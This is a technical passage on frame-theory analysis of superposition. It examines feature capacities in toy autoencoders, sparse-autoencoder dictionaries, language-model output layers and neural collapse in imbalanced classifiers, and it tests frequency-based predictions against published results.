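A second bound limits the loss for a single feature. If w_i lies entirely in eigenspaces with eigenvalues between λ_min and λ_max, then

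σ_i ≤ [(λ_max − λ_min)/(λ_max + λ_min)]².

For the triangle and the pair, the eigenvalues are 3/2 and 2, so the right-hand side is 1/49. Any five vectors whose frame operator has these eigenvalues have a total capacity of at least 3 × 48/49 ≈ 2.94, however much they mix the plane with the axis. This bound is 98% of 3, so a total that high is not evidence for separate blocks here.

Random directions also provide a baseline. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so each of n such vectors has a capacity of about d/(n + d − 1), and together they use about n/(n + d − 1) of the available capacity. For 1,024 vectors this is 67% in 512 dimensions, 89% in 128 dimensions and 99% in 16. Near-saturation in the widest networks is therefore an effect of training, but in the narrowest ones random vectors would come almost as close.

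Insufficient training can cause the opposite error, making features look shared when they would become dedicated with more training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained autoencoders with 20 features in 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and sharing had no benefit. After 1,500 training steps, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions at 99% sparsity. After 8,000 steps, all of them were dedicated. Sparse features appear in few training examples, so their vectors take longer to settle. Training a control network with as many dimensions as features takes little compute and can detect this problem.

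### Blocks that merge in the spectrum

Grouping features by eigenvalue doesn't always recover the blocks, because different blocks can have the same frame bound. In three dimensions, three perpendicular pairs of opposite unit vectors each have a frame bound of 2, so F = 2I, which has only one distinct eigenvalue. Six unit vectors along the axes of an icosahedron, which matched these pairs in the quadratic model, give the same F, capacities and leverage scores.

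The Gram matrix distinguishes the two arrangements. In the pairs, each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with one other feature and 0 with the remaining four. In the icosahedral arrangement, each feature has a squared overlap of 1/5 with all five others. Editing one feature would therefore disturb one other feature in the paired arrangement and five in the icosahedral one.

Merging is likely to be common when features are equally important, because training then gives many vectors similar lengths and repeats the same small shapes. Dedicated features of equal length merge too. The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues groups features by distinct eigenvalues, so one of its clusters can contain many blocks. Computing the eigenvectors of F gives an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions within a merged eigenspace, and these need not line up with any block.

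To recover the blocks, we can link two features whenever their squared cosine, (w_i·w_j)²/(a_ia_j), exceeds a small threshold. Each set of features connected through these links is a candidate block. If a candidate is a real block, its capacities should add up to approximately a whole number, the dimension of its subspace, and a_i/C_i should be roughly the same for all its members.

The blocks depend on the threshold. In the tilted example above, the squared cosine between w_4 and w_1 is 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 separates the triangle from the pair, but 0.02 joins all five features into one block. It is safer to try several thresholds and trust only the blocks that persist.

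### Why learned norms can't confirm the prediction

Every tight frame satisfies the fundamental frame inequality, so the norms within a tight block of a trained network must satisfy it too. Confirming that they do therefore doesn't support frame theory. Any network with tight blocks would pass this check, whatever the feature importances were and whatever led training to produce those blocks.

The more general Schur–Horn conditions are no better for this purpose, because every matrix W, even a random one, satisfies them for its own frame operator.

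A partial test is to run the splitting procedure on the trained norms, ignoring the angles. A saturated network can fail this test. For the triangle and the pair, all norms are 1, so the procedure predicts one tight frame in which every feature has capacity 3/5, but the actual capacities are 2/3 and 1/2. The frame potential is 2.25 + 2.25 + 4 = 8.5, while the minimum for these norms is 25/3 ≈ 8.33, so a saturated network need not minimize the frame potential. Passing the test would show only that the trained vectors have as little squared overlap as their lengths allow. Testing a prediction made before training requires computing the list of dedicated features from the importances and sparsities alone, then comparing it with the measured capacities.

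Applying the inequality to all features at once can also misidentify which ones are dedicated. If we add a sixth unit vector to the example, on a fourth axis of its own, the largest squared norm is 1 and the average per dimension is 6/4 = 1.5. The inequality therefore holds, even though the sixth feature has a dimension to itself.

The inequality can also fail when the longest vectors share a dimension. Suppose two opposite vectors, each with squared norm 10, share one axis, and two vectors with squared norm 1 each have an axis to themselves. The total squared norm per dimension is 22/3 ≈ 7.3, which is less than 10, so the inequality fails even though only the short vectors have dedicated dimensions.

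### Long vectors and very short ones

The last example shows that a vector's length is a poor guide to its capacity. Within a tight block, a longer vector has more capacity, but the frame bound differs from block to block, so lengths in different blocks aren't comparable. According to Scherlis and colleagues, if one vector in a saturated block grows while the network remains saturated, its capacity rises and it becomes more nearly perpendicular to the others, until its capacity reaches 1 and it separates into its own block. After that, its length can change without affecting any capacity.

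A capacity near 1 therefore indicates a dedicated dimension, provided the vector isn't negligible. A vector of length 0.001 on an otherwise unused axis also has capacity 1 but hardly represents anything, so the procedure starts by setting aside vectors close to zero.

A small error in the formula makes this problem much worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* prints the definition with a_i instead of a_i² in the numerator. If two features have perpendicular unit vectors and a third has the vector (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), the misprinted formula gives the third feature a value of 1, while its true capacity is about 2 × 10⁻¹². For 160 always-present features in 20 dimensions, the paper reports that every feature is dedicated, which is impossible because the capacities can't add up to more than 20. The misprinted formula would give this result if the network represents 20 features and shrinks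 the vectors of the other 140 almost to zero.

The same error affects the paper's claim of a new regime of "diffuse sharing". At 99% sparsity, the 160 features had a mean squared norm of about 1.40 and a reported value of about 0.08. Multiplying the two gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 of a tight frame with equal norms. Random directions would give about the same capacity, so the capacities alone don't show that training produced any particular arrangement.

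### Networks with unknown features

All these calculations assume that the columns of W are the feature vectors, which is true by construction in the toy models. In a language model, nobody has a complete list of features, and the columns of an ordinary weight matrix may not correspond to them. Ivanov and colleagues present their tools as applicable to any weight matrix, but they acknowledge that they verified saturation only in toy models and that nobody has directly measured whether each feature in other networks lies in a single eigenspace. They also attribute some of the clarity of their results to the autoencoder, whose gradient depends on the weights only through the Gram matrix.

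The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. Errors in the dictionary cause errors in the capacities. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several. If it represents a dedicated feature by two identical directions, each direction has capacity 1/2 and the feature appears to share its dimension.

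A missing direction has the opposite effect. Researchers often match features to dictionary directions by the absolute value of the cosine, so both members of an opposite pair can match the same direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found five pairs in which a feature's matching direction was never active when the feature was present, although pushing along that direction still changed the feature. If a dictionary contains only one direction where the network has an opposite pair, the calculation gives a dedicated dimension where two features share one.

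Saturation is also uninformative for large dictionaries, because with 32 directions per dimension, random directions would already reach about 97% of the maximum. This matters in practice because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

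## Predicting geometry when features differ in frequency

Most experiments so far have used equally frequent features. Elhage and colleagues mostly kept the sparsities equal, although their model allows them to differ. Real features differ widely in frequency, as words do. In the quadratic model, a feature that is half as frequent needs a coefficient twice as large to get its own dimension.

The simplest way to get a prediction from frame theory is to use each feature's frequency p_i, the probability that the feature is present, as its squared norm in the splitting procedure. We call this the frequency rule.

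The sum of the frequencies is E, the average number of active features. If no frequency exceeds E/d, all features share.

Frequencies fit frame theory better than importances do in at least one case. Suppose all features are rare, equally important and equal to 1 when present. Suppose also that their vectors have length 1 and no overlap w_i·w_j is positive. Features i and j occur together with probability p_ip_j, and their overlap causes an equal error in both. The loss is therefore the sum of p_ip_j(w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. Multiplying each vector by √p_i turns this sum into the frame potential of vectors with squared norms p_i, minus the constant terms that pair each vector with itself. Importances gave pair weights of I_i + I_j, which generally can't be written as a product of one factor for each feature.

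With d + 1 features, flipping the signs of some vectors can make every overlap in the best arrangement negative or zero, so the frequency rule is exact. For three features in the plane with frequencies q, p and p, the first gets its own axis when q ≥ 2p. If the values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the first feature gets its own axis when q > p, as in the comparison of importances. With more than 2d features, some overlaps must be positive, so this justification for the rule no longer applies.

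### One rarer feature among five

Elhage and colleagues tested unequal frequency with five equally important features in two dimensions. When every feature had a density of 0.05, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. They then changed the density of only one feature.

The other four vectors moved away from the changed feature's vector as the feature became more frequent and toward it as the feature became rarer. At a density about 2.5 times lower than the others', the best arrangement changed abruptly to one in which the rare feature's vector was zero and the other four formed two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors.

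Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. They could also use the failed runs to trace a separate loss curve for each arrangement, and the curves crossed at the density where the best arrangement changed.

A short calculation shows why they cross. If the rare feature has density q and the others have density p, the two pairs have a loss of

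q/3 − q²/4 + 2p²/3.

The first two terms are the error caused by ignoring the rare feature. With p = 0.05, the loss falls from 0.0177 at q = 0.05 to 0.0082 at q = 0.02. The pentagon's loss falls more slowly because most of its errors occur on inputs without the rare feature.

The frequency rule doesn't predict the jump. At q = 0.02 it gives the rare feature a capacity of 0.18 and each of the others 0.45, whereas after the jump the rare feature has 0 and each of the others has 1/2. As with importances, the rule can't predict that a network will give a feature no capacity.

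It also predicts that a more frequent feature gets its own axis once its density q reaches 0.2, four times the density p of the others. That would leave one axis for the other four features, and only two of them could share it without positive overlaps. Compared with two opposite pairs, this arrangement leaves out one more feature, which adds p/3 − p²/4 to the loss. It removes only qp/3, the loss from pairing the frequent feature with another. This arrangement therefore has a lower loss only if q exceeds 1 − 3p/4, which is about 0.96 here.

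We can't determine from the trained norms whether the inequality is useful. Five vectors in the plane with length about 1 satisfy it easily, and so do four. The inequality correctly allows both arrangements to have no dedicated features, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Mixed sparsities in larger networks

Ivanov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with mixed sparsities, but their appendix on these runs contains only one sentence. In it, they report the same proportionality between capacity and squared norm as in the main experiments, and they call the sparsity "uniform", apparently by mistake. The figures have placeholder captions, though one is labeled with 1,024 features, 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

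If each of the nine sparsities were equally common, about 512 features would be active on average, or two per dimension. A feature's frequency can't exceed 1, so none would reach two, and the frequency rule would give no feature its own dimension. The capacities would range from 0.45 for the most frequent features to 0.05 for the rarest.

The published material isn't enough to test this, because it doesn't list capacities or norms by sparsity. The reported proportionality doesn't help much, since C_i = a_i/κ_i holds for any weights. The theory doesn't settle the question either, because the argument that training leaves symmetrical tight frames in place assumes that all features are equally sparse.

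### Power-law frequencies and weight decay

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) report a much better documented study in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on 1,000 equally important features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α, with α between 0 (all equal) and 2 (very uneven). On average, one feature was active per input, and each active feature's value was drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

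They also varied weight decay, an extra step in each update. Positive weight decay shrinks each vector a little every time unless the loss keeps it long. What they call negative weight decay instead pulls every vector towards length 1.

With strong positive decay, vector lengths clustered near 0 or 1, and the features with vectors near length 1 tended to be the most frequent. The number of these features fell to roughly d, the number of dimensions. In the ideal case, the network represents only the d most frequent features, each in its own dimension. Liu and colleagues found results close to this ideal when α was above 1. With weak or negative decay, the networks represented almost all the features, and the vectors overlapped.

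The frequency rule gives a different answer from both. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions:

| α | Dedicated under the frequency rule | Dedicated in the ideal case with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 51 | 100 |

The last column has entries only where α is above 1. More importantly, the same frequencies led to very different geometries depending on weight decay, so no rule based on frequencies alone could predict them all.

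When the network ignores the rarer features, the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies, so for α above 1 it falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1) as the width d grows. When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from overlaps and falls roughly as 1/d over a broad range of frequency distributions. In larger runs with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline. The overlapping arrangements had much lower losses in these runs, so the dedicated dimensions came from the weight decay, not the reconstruction task.

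### Do the norms follow frequency?

More frequent features tend to have longer vectors, but the relationship is loose. With negative decay, the lengths formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below, and more frequent features were more likely to be in the longer group. At α = 1, the most common feature is 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest, yet both have vectors of length close to 1. This is partly because negative decay pushes all lengths towards 1, but the reconstruction task also favours a length of about 1, as it did when importances differed.

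About d²/2 vectors were longer than 1, or all of them when there were fewer than d²/2 features. Liu and colleagues describe this group as close to an equiangular tight frame. After rescaling to unit length, the vectors in the group had an average squared overlap of about 1/d. When frequencies were fairly even, the squared overlaps also varied much less than those of random vectors. An equiangular tight frame in d dimensions can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors, which is close to the size of the group.

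The frequency rule predicts nearly the opposite, that the most frequent features get axes of their own. In these networks, they shared the space almost equally. In 15 dimensions, about 112 features had vectors longer than 1. With an average squared overlap of 1/15, a typical member of this group has a capacity of about 0.12, and counting its overlaps with the shorter vectors would lower this further. In 100 dimensions, where nearly all 1,000 features belong to the group, the typical capacity is about 0.09. At α = 1, the frequency rule would give the 20 most frequent features a capacity of 1.

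The frame inequality predicts the geometry better from the trained norms than from the feature frequencies. For 1,000 vectors of length about 1 in 100 dimensions, the largest squared norm is about 1 and the sum of squared norms divided by the dimension is about 10, so a tight frame exists and no feature needs its own dimension. However, the networks didn't quite produce one. The average squared overlap is 0.0090 in a tight frame of 1,000 unit vectors in 100 dimensions and 0.0100 for random directions. In some networks, the measured average over all features was above 0.0100.

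These averages could hide a few very common features that come close to having their own dimension, because Liu and colleagues don't report capacities for individual features. For steep frequency distributions, they found that the most frequent features overlapped less than the rest, and that overlaps among the longer vectors varied more than overlaps among random vectors. They acknowledge that they could not solve for the best weights, and they base their account of steep distributions on a simplified picture.

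Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite this study as evidence that trained weights can resemble an equiangular tight frame, at least for the more frequent features. Their own recovery theorem for random inputs doesn't cover the mixture, because it assumes every feature has the same probability of being present.

### Output layers of language models

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, represented by its vector in the output layer. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

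All tokens were represented, since none had a vector of length zero, even though there were far more tokens than dimensions. The average vector length hardly depended on model size. The average squared cosine between two token vectors was roughly 1/d, although the measurements were noisy and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1 for all four tokenizers and all four text collections. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the 1/d of the small networks.

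In a model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, roughly the sizes in the smallest GPT-2, the frequency rule would give each of the 107 most common tokens its own dimension if the i-th most common token had a frequency proportional to 1/i. A typical token, with an average squared cosine of 1/768 to the other tokens, has a capacity of only about 0.015.

The result for the typical token doesn't refute the prediction about the 107 tokens. Only about 0.4% of pairs include one of them, so the average would look almost the same whether or not they had their own dimensions. Liu and colleagues don't compare the length of each token's vector with its frequency either. Both comparisons are easy to make, since these models' weights are public and the capacity formula needs only the output layer.

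Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every token's vector changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the vectors' lengths, overlaps and capacities can change. A capacity measured in an output layer therefore depends partly on the common vector that training happened to produce.

### Classes of different sizes

Image classifiers offer a cleaner test because researchers have derived the exact lengths of their final-layer vectors. Here, classes take the place of features. The final layer has one vector w_k for each of the K classes, and class k has n_k of the N training examples.

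When all classes are the same size and training continues long after the classifier stops making errors, the activation vectors of each class converge to their mean. The class means, minus their overall average, form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and the vectors w_k line up with them. This is called neural collapse. The K vectors form an equiangular tight frame in K − 1 dimensions, so each class has a capacity of (K − 1)/K.

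Theorists usually study a simplified version that treats the final activation vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector. The loss penalizes the squared lengths of the vectors w_k with weight λ_W and the squared lengths of the activation vectors with weight λ_H.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, solved this model for squared error and classes of any size, without offsets. If there are at least as many dimensions as classes, the best class vectors are all orthogonal, and

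‖w_k‖² = √(n_kλ_H/λ_W) − Nλ_H.

If the formula gives a negative value, the vector is zero. The formula can be derived from the orthogonality as follows. Let z be the score that class k gives its own examples, with a target of 1. The smallest total penalty for producing a score of z is z√(λ_Wλ_Hn_k), and the squared error adds n_k(1 − z)²/(2N). The sum is smallest at z = 1 − N√(λ_Wλ_H/n_k), provided this is positive. Multiplying z by √(n_kλ_H/λ_W) gives the squared length.

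So the squared length grows roughly with the square root of the class size, and a class vanishes if n_k is at most N²λ_Wλ_H. In one of their experiments, Dang and colleagues used ten classes of images with between 100 and 500 examples each, 3,000 in all. For two illustrative penalties, with λ_W = λ_H, the formula gives:

| Examples in class | Squared length, penalties 0.001 | Squared length, penalties 0.004 |
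|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| 400 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| 300 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 0 |

With the larger penalties, classes of up to 144 examples vanish. In the experiment, the trained vectors approached the predicted geometry, with errors of at most 0.05 by the end.

That experiment can't test the frame inequality, because the network had 2,048 dimensions for ten classes. When there are at least as many dimensions as vectors, the arrangement with the least frame potential is orthogonal, whatever the vectors' lengths.

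Dang and colleagues also solved the case where the number of dimensions, d, is smaller than the number of classes. Classes smaller than the d-th largest get zero vectors. Classes tied with the d-th largest share whatever dimensions the larger ones leave. With the ten classes above in five dimensions, and penalties of 0.001, the four largest classes get a dimension each, the two classes with 300 examples share the fifth, and the other four get zero vectors.

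The frequency rule gets this wrong. The class sizes add up to 3,000, or 600 per dimension, and the largest class has only 500 examples. The rule therefore predicts that all ten classes share dimensions, with capacities from 0.83 down to 0.17. The splitting procedure correctly finds four dedicated classes and two on the remaining axis if it is applied to the optimal squared lengths instead. But those lengths come from the solution, so they can't be used to predict it. The result for fewer dimensions than classes has also been proved but not yet tested, since the experiments on unequal classes had at least as many dimensions as classes.

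### When small classes merge

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low softmax probability for the correct class. With this loss, small classes merge instead of vanishing. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang and colleagues studied datasets in which all large classes had one size and all small classes had another. As the ratio of large to small increased, the angles between the small classes' vectors shrank. Beyond a certain ratio, the angles were zero and the lengths equal, so the network gave all the small classes the same probability on any input. Fang and colleagues called this minority collapse. If s classes have the same vector, none of them can have a capacity above 1/s.

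Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, found the exact threshold for activation vectors without negative entries, such as the outputs of a ReLU. When there are at least as many dimensions as classes, class k collapses if

n_k ≤ N²λ_Wλ_H·K/(K − 1).

For ten classes, this is only 11% higher than the threshold for squared error. The class mean is then zero, but w_k is zero only if every class collapses. Otherwise, w_k equals the vector shared by all the other collapsed classes.

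Hong and Ling's *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) derives a similar threshold without requiring the entries to be nonnegative. In their experiments, minority collapse matched the predicted penalty, but the prediction for when all the classes collapse together was less accurate. With three large classes and seven small ones, the predicted penalty was 0.0102, while the actual value was between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

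### A case where the splitting procedure fails with the correct norms

Below the collapse threshold, Dang and colleagues (2024) derived every length and angle. The class means are orthogonal. Write g_k for √n_k times the score margin, which is the amount by which the correct class beats the others, and G for the sum of all the g_k. Up to a common factor,

‖w_k‖² = K(K − 2)g_k + G and w_k·w_j = G − K(g_k + g_j).

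Larger classes have larger margins, so they have longer vectors. The vectors w_k add up to zero and therefore span only K − 1 dimensions.

One of their experiments used ten image classes with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, two classes of each size. Using the penalties from that experiment (λ_W = 0.0001 and λ_H = 0.00001, for two of the three networks), we can compute the exact optimum and compare it with the splitting procedure in the nine dimensions that the vectors span:

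| Examples in class | Squared length, relative to the smallest classes | Capacity from splitting procedure | Capacity in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.27 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3,000 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The fundamental frame inequality fails for these norms, and the procedure gives the six largest classes a dimension each. In the optimum, however, no class has its own dimension, and the capacities are almost equal even though the squared lengths differ by more than a factor of two. Since the network has more than nine dimensions, all ten vectors could have been orthogonal. In the experiments, measures of distance from the predicted geometry fell to small values during training for all three networks.

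The procedure fails because cross-entropy doesn't penalise squared overlap, and a negative overlap between two classes helps to separate them. In this solution, adding a suitable common vector to every w_k would make them all orthogonal, and so give each class a capacity of 1, without changing any probability. Weight decay rules this out, because the total squared length is smallest when the vectors add up to zero.

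Thrampoulidis and colleagues analysed a related problem in *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), where the vector lengths depend only on the number of classes, K, and the ratio of their sizes. In the solution, as Dang and colleagues (2024) summarise it, each example scores 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for the others. The Gram matrix of the class vectors is the square root of ZZᵀ, where the matrix Z lists the scores of all training examples.

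For two large classes and two small ones, with a size ratio of 10, the nonzero eigenvalues of this Gram matrix are in the proportions √10, √5.5 and 1, so the vectors are not a tight frame. Their squared lengths are about 2.167 for the large classes and 1.086 for the small ones. The sum of the squared lengths divided by the three dimensions is 2.169, so the frame inequality barely holds. Assuming a tight frame again gives the wrong capacities even though the norms are correct. It predicts 0.999 for each large class and 0.50 for each small one, but the actual capacities are 0.74 and 0.63.

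### Removing the effect of class size

*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (November 2026) shows that class frequencies affect the geometry through the weights they create in the loss. An ordinary loss averages over examples, so a class with ten times as many examples counts ten times as much. The paper instead averages the loss within each class before combining the classes. Even with unequal class sizes, the best class vectors and class means then form an equiangular tight frame again and line up with each other.

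The result holds for cross-entropy with or without offsets. But for binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, removing the offsets prevents the class vectors from lining up with the class means unless there are only two classes.

The frequency rule would predict the same unequal capacities for both ways of averaging the loss, because the class sizes are the same. But with the class-averaged loss, every class has capacity (K − 1)/K. The resulting equal norms satisfy the frame inequality, as the norms of any tight frame do.
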